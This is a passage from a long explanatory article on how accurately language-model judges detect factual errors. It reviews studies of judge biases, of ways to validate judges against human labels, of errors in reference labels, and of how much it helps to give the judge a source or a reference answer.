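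GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed much better with each other, with a kappa of 0.51. That could mean they detected the same errors, or that both favored long, grammatical answers. Newer judges do share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined the most confident verdicts that contradicted the human labels from Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Three language-model judges gave the same verdict as Jev in 96% of these cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but a second judge's agreement is still weaker confirmation than it appears.

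GPT-4's ratings ranged from 582 to 1482, while the crowd's ranged only from 921 to 1091. The wider range shows that GPT-4 chose decisively and consistently, but not that it chose for the right reasons. A judge that always picked the longer answer would also produce a wide range, and GPT-4 gave its lowest rating to short, ungrammatical answers whose facts were correct. Since nobody had to mark the errors, the experiment can't be used to calculate recall or precision for any group.

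### Whether newer judges have the same weaknesses

The preference for long answers has changed since 2023. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same pairs of answers to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then padded one of the answers with extra words. Padding made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose an answer. It made all five newer judges less likely to choose it, to the point of favoring the worse answer when the better one was padded. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 of each 2026 judge's verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older judges.

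Judges still differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges*, an April 2026 comparison, found that three judges preferred expanded answers, a Claude model preferred the shorter originals and GPT-4o was neutral. However, the expanded answers were padded with words that added no content, whereas the long answers in Wu and Aji's experiment contained more advice. Neither study shows whether a current judge would still prefer a fuller answer despite a few false details.

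In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from that year, as a judge. They took the answers of a model that did well on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions, and changed one important fact in each by hand. In another version, they had an AI rewrite the answers in a sarcastic tone without altering the facts. The judge compared the answers on correctness, style and three other criteria before giving an overall verdict. The false facts reduced the model's overall score by 13%, and the sarcasm reduced it by 96%. Listing correctness as a separate criterion evidently doesn't help much if the overall verdict is what counts.

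Using the correctness score alone avoids that problem if the judge scores correctness separately from the other criteria, but there is reason to doubt that judges do. In the later Arena-Hard-Auto study, Feuer and colleagues tested four judges, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, and found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria they scored. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to wording, found correlations of at least 0.9 between its judge's scores for different aspects of a model's reasoning, and kept only the overall score.

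Such correlations do not prove a halo effect, because a strong model may really be more accurate, more complete and better written. Human raters are prone to the effect too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay grading, initially suggested that the effect was at least as strong in the judges as in trained people. But when the researchers compared judges and people on the same scoring scheme, no judge showed a stronger effect than the more affected human rater. Planted errors offer a cleaner test, since changing a date should lower only the accuracy score.

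Does it help to put each criterion in its own prompt, as it did for GPT-4? The later results are mixed:

- GPT-4o judged answers to prompts with images worse on every measure when it had to apply all the criteria at once, according to *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for such judges.
- On Arena-Hard-Auto, scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of the models intact, as Feuer and colleagues report.
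- Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on sets of answers that people had already graded. The choice did not alter their main conclusions, including the finding that different judges make the same mistakes.

A simpler measure is to add a sentence about accuracy to the judge's usual instructions. Lail and Markham (2026) tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using the factual part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The judge scores four answers to each question from 1 to 10 and succeeds if the correct answer gets the single highest score. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 76.4% of the questions without the added sentence and 77.9% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 71.6% to 75.7%. The gain for GPT-5.4 could be chance, and Sonnet's is about as large as the margin of error on this part of the benchmark.

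Asking for the score eight times and taking the average helped far more, raising GPT-5.4 to 86.7% and Sonnet to 84.7% without the extra sentence. Much of this gain probably came from breaking ties, which counted as failures. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of the questions with one score per answer and on 4.5% with eight. With both repeated scoring and the extra sentence, GPT-5.4 reached 89.1% and Sonnet 87.1%. Lail and Markham had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so judges that reason before scoring may benefit less from either technique.

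A separate prompt for accuracy remains a sensible default. It adds requests, but Rao and Callison-Burch report that the cost rises by much less than the number of requests. The best evidence that a separate prompt helps with factual errors is still the 2023 result for GPT-4. None of the later studies repeats that experiment, with planted errors and answers of different lengths, on a judge from 2026.

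Current judges can be very accurate when the question is narrow and they have the information needed to answer it. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 600 difficult questions along with an AI's answers and the verified correct answers. The judges only had to say whether the AI's answer was right, and their average accuracy was 96.5%. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the judges' own verdict became the reference label for any item on which at least 90% of the tested setups agreed, and people decided only the other 47 items. The task also required comparison more than knowledge, since the judges could see the correct answer.

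Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. Switching models changed leniency by as much as 56 percentage points, and detailed instructions lowered it by 29 points.

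## Who is right when the judge and the human disagree

Wu and Aji knew which answers were flawed because they had planted the flaws. When models make errors by themselves, nobody knows the right verdict beforehand, and looking up every fact in every answer takes a lot of work. Researchers can reduce that work by checking only the disputes. A judge and a person grade the same answers separately, and someone with more time checks the answers on which they disagree. If the graders decide only whether an answer contains an error, exactly one of them is right in each dispute.

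### GPT-4 and time-limited crowd workers

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) relied on GPT-4 to count factual errors in other models' answers, so they tested whether its counts were meaningful. They had an open model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, answer 100 questions about science, history and everyday life from a Reddit forum. They chose Falcon because GPT-4 found errors in about half of its answers.

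Mitchell and colleagues had GPT-4 count the inaccuracies in each answer without sources or web search. They told it that eloquent answers may still contain many inaccuracies, so it should be critical, and that it should give its reasons before the number. Crowd workers on Prolific, paid $15 to $18 an hour, counted errors in the same answers. People and GPT-4 may divide a passage into facts differently, so the researchers compared only whether each had found any error.

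GPT-4 and the crowd workers agreed on 61% of the answers. That is low, because if GPT-4 flagged half of them, chance alone would produce 50% agreement however the workers voted, and kappa would be about 0.22. The authors carefully checked 30 of the disputed answers and found that GPT-4 was right on 23 (77%).

With so few cases, the standard error is 7.8 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 61% to 92%. Even at the low end, GPT-4 was right more often than the workers. But the figure combines disputes where GPT-4 found errors the workers missed with disputes where the workers flagged sound answers, so it doesn't measure GPT-4's recall.

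The authors also had an interest in the outcome, since much of their paper depended on GPT-4's verdicts. They don't say whether they knew which verdict was GPT-4's when they settled a dispute. If they read its explanations before deciding, those may have influenced them.

### Errors that both graders miss

The result can be turned into an estimate of overall accuracy by assuming that both graders were right whenever they agreed:

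GPT-4: 61% + 0.77 × 39% = 91%

Crowd workers: 61% + 0.23 × 39% = 70%

These figures are upper limits because nobody rechecked an answer when GPT-4 and the workers agreed, even if both had missed a false date. The table shows how the estimates fall if some of the agreed verdicts were wrong.

| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | GPT-4's accuracy | Crowd workers' accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
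| 0% | 91% | 70% | 21 points |
| 10% | 85% | 64% | 21 points |
| 20% | 79% | 58% | 21 points |

Mistakes that the judge and the human share don't change the difference in their accuracy, because they count equally against both. Checking only the disagreements is therefore a sound way to find out which grader is more accurate, but it can't show how accurate either one is.

Language-model judges and crowd workers are likely to share some mistakes. A worker may believe a popular misconception that is also in the model's training data, and both can miss a subtle error. They can also agree by accident that an answer is faulty. GPT-4 might flag one sentence and the worker another, and one of them could be wrong.

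Checking a random sample of the agreed verdicts as well would address this. If thirty checks found no mistakes, the error rate among those verdicts could still be as high as about 10%, but GPT-4's accuracy would lie between roughly 85% and 91%, leaving aside the uncertainty about the disputes.

### Labels from more careful annotators

GPT-4's advantage over hurried crowd workers may not extend to better annotators. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested models against the published labels of four datasets, most of which came from trained annotators or the majority vote of several people. The task was to judge whether a news summary, a reply in a conversation, a claim based on Wikipedia edits or a paraphrase was grounded in a source.

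Nahum and colleagues sampled 160 items from each dataset. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, judged every item under four differently worded prompts. For each item, the researchers averaged the eight probabilities that the models gave to "supported" into one verdict. Two of the researchers then judged the items on which this verdict contradicted the published label. They saw neither the label nor the verdict, which makes bias less of a concern than in the earlier study. They discussed the items on which they differed.

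The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Type of text (dataset) | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Disputes in which the models were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Conversation (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Wikipedia claims (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

One item was wrongly labeled "unsupported" in the published data. Its source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the reply was "She is the nominee in 2016." The models gave a 98% probability that the source supported the reply, and the authors agreed. In another item, the published label wrongly accepted a paraphrase that turned a man's twin into his "twin father".

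Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, a high rate for datasets that researchers use to grade models. The true rate may be higher, since nobody rechecked the labels the models accepted.

Even so, the models were right in only about 46% of all disputes, while GPT-4 was right in 77% of its disputes with the Prolific workers. The same calculation as before gives a ceiling of about 85% for the models and 87% for the published labels. A judge that is clearly better than hurried crowd workers may therefore be no better than trained annotators. The two studies also used different tasks, so the quality of the human labels probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

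### Using the judge's confidence

The models were right more often when they were more confident. When their averaged probability was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Nahum and colleagues therefore suggest sending disputes to experts only when the models' confidence is above a chosen level. This saves work, but some label errors will remain, because some of the labels that the models disputed with less confidence were also wrong.

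For large training sets that people may not have time to review, Nahum and colleagues tried reversing or deleting the labels that the models confidently rejected. This improved small models trained on the data by up to 4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen labels did not help. Automatic reversal would be riskier in a test set, where each wrong correction distorts the score of every model tested.

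Confidence is less informative when the models make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. In the formula, k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine contradicted the reference label on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item in the whole test. Some of those labels may be wrong, so unanimous disagreement with a label is a good reason to recheck it, but not enough evidence to overturn it.

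### What the agreement figures compare

Nahum and colleagues also had Mechanical Turk workers judge 400 of the 640 items, with three workers per item. They measured agreement within each group with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Annotators | Kappa, all items judged | Kappa, disputed items only |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 under four prompts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
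| PaLM 2 under four prompts | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Four different models | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Two experts before discussion | not measured | 0.49 |
| Two experts after discussion | not measured | 0.85 |

GPT-4's 0.71 is not directly comparable with the experts' 0.49, because the experts judged only the disputed items, which were harder. On those items, GPT-4's figure was 0.57.

Even that comparison is misleading, because GPT-4's figure measures one model's agreement with itself. If GPT-4 misreads a source the same way under all four prompts, it agrees with itself perfectly but is still wrong. It is fairer to compare the two experts before their discussion with the four different models, and the experts agreed more, at 0.49 against 0.39. The experts' 0.85 came after a discussion meant to resolve their differences, so it doesn't measure independent agreement either.

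Of the verdicts that the experts changed after discussion, 69% went from "supported" to "unsupported", typically because one expert had noticed a problem that the other had overlooked. Experts miss errors too, so a single expert's reading is a weak basis for a reference label.

The workers' kappa of 0.07 is barely above chance. When all three workers called a text supported, both the published and the corrected labels marked it unsupported in 38% of cases. Workers needed only 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, and had at most six minutes per item. Nahum and colleagues rejected 1,163 submissions, nearly half the total, for reasons such as copied text or explanations that contradicted the verdict. They acknowledge that they deliberately studied the low end of the crowd and that trained workers might do better. Workers who completed more items were more accurate, either because they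 learned or because the careful ones stayed.

Stricter screening of crowd workers does not guarantee accurate ratings. Nahum and colleagues also analyzed SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries rated by experts and by crowd workers who each had at least 10,000 approved tasks. The workers' agreement with one another was about 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for graded scales, not far below the experts' 0.58. Yet their ratings barely correlated with the experts' ratings, so the workers apparently shared a standard that differed from the experts'.

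### How corrected labels change a judge's score

Nahum and colleagues measured how much label errors distort a judge's measured performance by computing ROC AUC for nine models against both the published and the corrected labels. ROC AUC applies to a judge that gives each text a score, such as the probability that the source supports it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen supported text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, ROC AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff score that separates the two verdicts.

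GPT-4's ROC AUC rose from 0.81 when scored against the published labels to 0.93 against the corrected ones, and its accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. ROC AUC also rose from 0.81 to 0.91 for GPT-4o and from 0.75 to 0.86 for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on the published labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth, probably because it had learned the annotators' mistakes.

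Part of GPT-4's gain comes from how the researchers corrected the labels. They could change a label only where the combined verdict of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 contradicted it, so every correction moved the label toward that verdict. Correcting labels that the two models had wrongly accepted would have lowered their scores. For example, if one in ten of the accepted labels is wrong, the models' combined accuracy is about 78% rather than 85%.

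The gains for GPT-4o and Llama 3 are somewhat better evidence, because neither model was used to choose which labels to recheck. But they may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4. The study shows that label errors can make a judge look worse than it is, but it probably overstates the size of this effect.

### Finding the rare bad summary

Adjudicating disputes shows which grader is right more often, but someone using a grader to find errors also needs to know its recall and precision. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, calculated both on SummEval. They treated the ratings of three developers of summarization systems as correct and counted a summary as unacceptable if its rating was 3 or lower out of 5. The developers rated four qualities, including consistency, which is how well the source article supports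 the summary.

Of the summaries, 9.6% were unacceptable on consistency. GPT-4 caught 71% of them, and 65% of its flags were correct. The crowd workers caught 17%, and only 8% of their flags were correct. Random flags would have been correct about 9.6% of the time, so the crowd's ratings were useless for this purpose. The same crowd ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' in the analysis by Nahum and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence against crowd workers.

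GPT-4 did better but still missed nearly three in ten unsupported summaries, and more than a third of its flags were false alarms. It did worse on other qualities, catching only 48% of the incoherent summaries.

Combining GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B gave an F1 score of 0.72 for unacceptable consistency, compared with 0.69 for the best single model. Claude sometimes marked a summary as inconsistent because it lacked a central theme, and a second model could correct that. A panel of three weaker models did no better than the best of the three.

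Some of the apparent mistakes may again be errors in the reference labels. Li and colleagues found spelling errors in summaries that the models had flagged but the developers had accepted as fluent. Since nobody adjudicated all the disputes, GPT-4's precision could be higher than 65%.

### How OpenAI has checked its own graders

AI companies use judges to report how often their new models make factual errors, so the accuracy of those judges affects the published rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a check of one such judge, a language model with web access that extracted claims from answers to typical ChatGPT conversations and marked the false ones. People independently judged the same claims and agreed with the judge on 75% of them. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the judge "tends to correctly identify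 more factual errors than humans".

This resembles Mitchell and colleagues' result, but lacks the figures needed to calculate a ceiling. OpenAI doesn't report the number of claims, the people's qualifications or how many disputes the grader got right.

A grader can find more real errors than people do and still be wrong in most of their disputes. Suppose they disagree about 25 claims. The grader flags 20 that people accepted and is right in 10 of those cases. People flag the other 5, which the grader accepted, and are right every time. The grader has found 10 real errors and the people only 5, but the people are right in 15 of the 25 disputes. A grader that tends to flag too much would produce this pattern.

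The people also judged only claims that the grader had extracted. If it skipped a false statement, the check could not reveal the omission.

OpenAI used the grader to report that GPT-5's reasoning version had a 65% lower rate of false claims than the earlier model o3. If the grader made errors at the same rates on both models' answers, the reduction would only look smaller than it is, but the comparison would be misleading if the grader accepted GPT-5's mistakes more readily. An overall rate of agreement between the grader and humans can't rule this out, but separate rates for each model's answers could.

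Jain and colleagues' test of their Gemini-based checker is more informative because they had reference labels for every sentence, not just the disputed ones.

Two later OpenAI reports give less detail about validation in their hallucination sections. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a grader with web access checked answers to three sets of difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, but doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people. The 75% agreement from 2025 can't be assumed to apply, because both the grader and the answers may have changed.

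OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. The second measure helps because it starts from a human complaint about a specific statement, although users can be wrong. OpenAI doesn't say in that section who or what graded the answers, or whether anyone checked the grades.

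Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes their complaint that the description of the hallucination benchmark "doesn't even include the number of test items". Without that number, readers can't calculate a margin of error for the reported improvement, even if every grade is correct.

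## What a judge misses when it sees only the answer

OpenAI's graders could search the web, but the judges tested in 2023 by Wu and Aji and by Mitchell and colleagues saw only a question and its answers. Such a judge can check a statement only against what it learned in training.

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model so that it predicts text well. The model absorbs many facts this way, but stores no list of them and no record of their sources. If an answer says that builders finished the Eiffel Tower in 1899, the date conflicts with many training texts, and the judge will probably flag the error. The judge may miss the same mistake about a village church, because the right year may have appeared in only one training text or in none.

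### How a judge's memory fails

A judge that never learned a fact may accept a false statement or reject a true one. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 graded 4,530 answers to questions about statistics that a program had computed from solar-cell research data. When Opus saw the correct values, its verdicts matched the reference labels 99.4% of the time. Without those values, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, fell from 0.98 to 0.56, and Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers. The published figures imply that it also accepted about 11% of the wrong ones. This is an extreme case, since few training texts would contain such statistics.

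A judge can reject correct answers and accept outdated ones when facts have changed since its training data ended. If a company has replaced its chief executive since then, the judge may flag an answer that names the new executive and pass one that names the old. Telling the judge today's date may make it more cautious, but doesn't supply the new name. The problem grows the longer the judge is in use, so a good test result in January is weak evidence that it will check answers about current events accurately in December.

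A judge can also rely on false information from its training. *OpenFactCheck* (2024), a framework for testing factual accuracy, attributes knowledge errors to either missing knowledge or false knowledge absorbed in training. A longer paper on OpenFactCheck from the same year adds that models do not recognize the gaps in their knowledge and sometimes make confident claims about things they have not learned. Both papers describe models that answer questions, but a judge is the same kind of model and has the same weakness.

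A judge may reject correct answers because they differ from its own. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check answers to questions that each had one correct answer. It wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. They suspect that the question prompted Gemini to recall its own answer and reject anything that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

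A judge is likely to approve a falsehood that both it and the model that wrote the answer have learned. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, that judges may fail in the same ways as the models they grade. Adding more judges only partly helps, since the nine judges described earlier were equivalent to about two independent ones.

Fluent wording makes errors harder to find because it removes the signs that would make a reader suspicious. The same healthcare review lists overvaluing fluent but weak reasoning as a known bias of judges. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that good answers were harder for models to critique than poor ones.

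Checking an answer for internal contradictions doesn't make up for a missing source. When Kumar and colleagues added a contradiction detector to a judge that had no source, the judge's recall fell from 65% to 30%, although it also raised fewer false alarms. The faulty answers were internally consistent and contradicted only the source.

### Three early tests: FELM, FBI and JudgeBench

For *FELM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected answers from ChatGPT, split them into short segments and had people mark the factual errors. GPT-4 judged the answers with a balanced accuracy of 67.1%, and ChatGPT judged its own with 55.9%. Some judges in the experiments had outside evidence, so these figures may be too high for judges working from memory alone.

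*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses planted errors, in a test called FBI. GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers and then altered them, for example by changing 1987 to 1887 or Poland to London, and people checked every alteration. The altered answers include 483 with factual faults, 69 of which omit an important fact rather than state a false one, and 516 with changes that should not affect the score.

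GPT-4 Turbo then scored the original and altered answers separately. The table shows how often both answers got the same score under each of four sets of instructions.

| Instructions to GPT-4 Turbo | Score unchanged despite a factual fault | Score unchanged after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Explain and give a score | 54% | 71% |
| Give a score only | 67% | 83% |
| Apply a detailed scoring guide | 73% | 96% |
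| Look for invented content and apply a scoring guide | 76% | 97% |

The detailed instructions seem to have made GPT-4 Turbo worse at noticing errors, but they also made it less likely to change the score of a sound answer. If every changed score counts as a flag, balanced accuracy is between 58% and 62% in all four rows. These figures are rough because the harmless changes came from other kinds of tasks as well. The scoring guides also used a scale of only 1 to 3, which leaves little room to deduct points for one wrong date.

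GPT-4 Turbo sometimes mentioned an error in its explanation without lowering the score. But counting those cases as detections improved the results only slightly, so it had apparently missed most of the errors it didn't penalize.

Giving the judge a correct answer for comparison helped far more. GPT-4 Turbo then gave full marks to 11% of the answers with factual faults, but it also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless rewrites. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to only 1% of the faulty answers, but this is weak evidence that it detected the faults, because it also withheld full marks from 87% of the harmless rewrites.

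In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested judges on errors that a model had made by itself. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer to each with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, style was of little help to the judge. The judge saw each of the 350 pairs in both orders and failed a pair if its two choices contradicted each other.

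GPT-4o chose correctly in 50.9% of the pairs when given simple instructions and in 56.6% when told to work out its own answer first. Tan and colleagues compare these scores with 50% for random guessing. But a judge that picked at random separately for each order of the two answers would score only 25%, so GPT-4o was not just guessing.

Knowledge questions remained difficult for models that reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning can expose a faulty deduction, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini chose correctly in 80.9% of all pairs but only 67.5% of those on college-level knowledge. Raising the effort from low to high improved its accuracy from 69% to 90% on reasoning problems, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge questions, a gain that could be due to chance.

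Judges also tended to choose the right answer about as often as they answered the question correctly themselves. On the knowledge questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 61% and chose correctly in 62% of the pairs, while GPT-4o solved 49% and chose correctly in 51%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception, solving 33% but choosing correctly in 49%.

Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to test whether judges are worse at detecting their own mistakes. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. Tan and colleagues conclude that Claude's pairs were harder in general, because GPT-4o also did slightly worse on them, at 53.9% compared with 56.6% on its own. This may explain part of the drop. Still, Claude did better than GPT-4o on the first set and worse on the second. These results may understate the problem, because JudgeBench leaves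 out questions that the answering model got wrong on every attempt. Those questions probably include the errors that the model would be least likely to detect as a judge.

### Results for newer judges

More recent tests use different questions, so their figures can't be compared directly with these, but they show that judges still depend heavily on having a correct answer. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether 316 long pieces of reasoning reached the right answer. When the judges were given a reference answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 71% to 82% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 60% to 89%. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, rose from 40% to 80%, which was higher than GPT-5.2 scored without a reference.

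Judges need less help when the evidence is in the text itself. A judge can find a false step by reading the proof, but it may not be able to tell from a sentence alone that a date in it is wrong. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.5% at deciding whether proofs were acceptable. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about 100 times cheaper to run, did as well on this decision.

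### The same judges with and without the source

To isolate the effect of the source, Kumar and colleagues ran the same judges on the same answers and changed only what the judges saw. In one case, a user had asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, potentially rising to $400 to $500.

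The main comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged each claim with and without that document. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without it and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The document made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

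These labels record whether the document supports the answer, so near-chance results without the document are largely due to the test's design and don't show that the judges know little about the world. On the questions with one correct answer, Gemini scored 64.5% without the supporting text and 85.2% with it. Newer models may narrow this gap as they learn more facts, but a judge can't work out what a company's private file contains from general knowledge.

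Giving the judge the source mainly reduced false alarms. On the 1,100 claims, the share of supported claims that the judge flagged fell from 43% to 15%. It is less clear whether the source also helped judges find more errors. In another set of answers with 562 marked errors, Gemini found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it under the generous method of matching complaints to errors. Under the strict method, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it, but this method gave the judge without the source credit for quoting large parts of the text, even when its complaint was about something else.

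The source barely helped on summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 70.0%, perhaps because Gemini could not find the relevant passage. On translations out of English into two languages, the original text lowered recall by 7 to 11 points.

Kumar and colleagues work for Hosho, a company in this business, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They recorded their predictions before the experiments, but in a private repository where outsiders can't check the dates. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set, and 50 went in the expected direction. The main comparison is among their strongest evidence because it uses existing human labels and doesn't depend on matching complaints to errors.

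### When a correct answer misleads the judge

Many projects already have a reference answer for each question and may want to use it in place of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this substitution on news summaries, using 320 sentences with errors and 312 without.

| What Gemini saw besides the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
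| The news article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| A correct summary written by a person | 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| The article and the correct summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

The correct summary did not help by itself, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Two accurate summaries of the same article can include different details, so the judge may call a sentence unsupported when its details are in the article but not in the reference summary. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Gemini relied on the summary because comparing two short texts is easier than finding a passage in an article, but they did not test this explanation.

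On questions with only one right answer, giving Gemini the reference answer raised its balanced accuracy to 91.9%, compared with 85.2% when it was given the supporting text. Part of this advantage is trivial, since a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference.

### Revising answers on an uninformed judge's advice

Some systems send a judge's criticisms back to the model that wrote the answer so it can revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the criticisms, small open models revised their own answers, and software scored the results. On the factual questions, the uninformed judge received the question but not the supporting text. On the other two tasks, it didn't receive the instructions in one or the arithmetic problem in the other. Most real systems don't restrict the judge as much as those two tasks did.

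| What the model received | Instructions followed | Factual questions right | Arithmetic problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from an uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Complaints from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| A program's exact verdict | 90% | 81% | 91% |

When the task was to follow instructions, the uninformed judge's complaints led the model to fix 90 failures but break 331 requirements it had already met. When asked to revise without any complaints, the model fixed 98 failures and broke 56 requirements. In a smaller test, the share of instructions followed kept falling over three rounds, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

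Gemini did nearly as much harm when it saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, such as length and format. A company that keeps its rules in a hidden system prompt could have this problem if it doesn't show them to the judge.

The evidence for factual answers is weaker. Accuracy fell by about 4 points after the uninformed judge's complaints and by 3 after a simple request to revise. Much of the loss may therefore have come from revision itself. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the complaints, accuracy fell by 7 points without the supporting text and rose by 16 with it. Stronger models might also reject more of the bad advice than these small models did.

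### Errors that a judge misses even with the source

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studied AI systems that turn conversations into stored notes. A note can keep a claim but drop the doubt around it. For example, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" might become "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026". Another program could then give Alice access to files based on a rumor.

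Kwon showed judges 44 pairs of a source and a stored note, and asked whether each note would mislead a later reader. A human labeler had flagged 20 of the notes as misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of the 20, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10. The judges often explained that the note preserved the core fact. They had checked whether the note kept the source's claim, but not whether it stated the claim with more certainty than the source did.

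In a second set, where the sources expressed doubt in deliberately unusual phrases such as "rumor has it", Haiku found 92% of the misleading notes. So it could recognize when a note left out the source's doubt, at least when the source expressed that doubt conspicuously.

The test had only 20 flagged notes, so Haiku's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 86%. Kwon labeled the notes and also built a word-list program that competes with the judges. When Kwon labeled a set of notes made from emails a second time, only 77% of the decisions to flag or pass a note matched the first round. Different instructions might also have produced better verdicts from the judges.

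A more specific question may help. Kwon asked Haiku whether a single sentence expressed doubt or named who had said something, and required it to quote the words that showed this. Haiku found 79% of the sentences that expressed doubt and 60% of those that attributed a statement to someone, compared with 62% and 45% for the word lists. But when Kwon used these checks to look for misleading notes that the word-list program had passed, all three new flags were wrong.

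### What to show a judge and what to leave out

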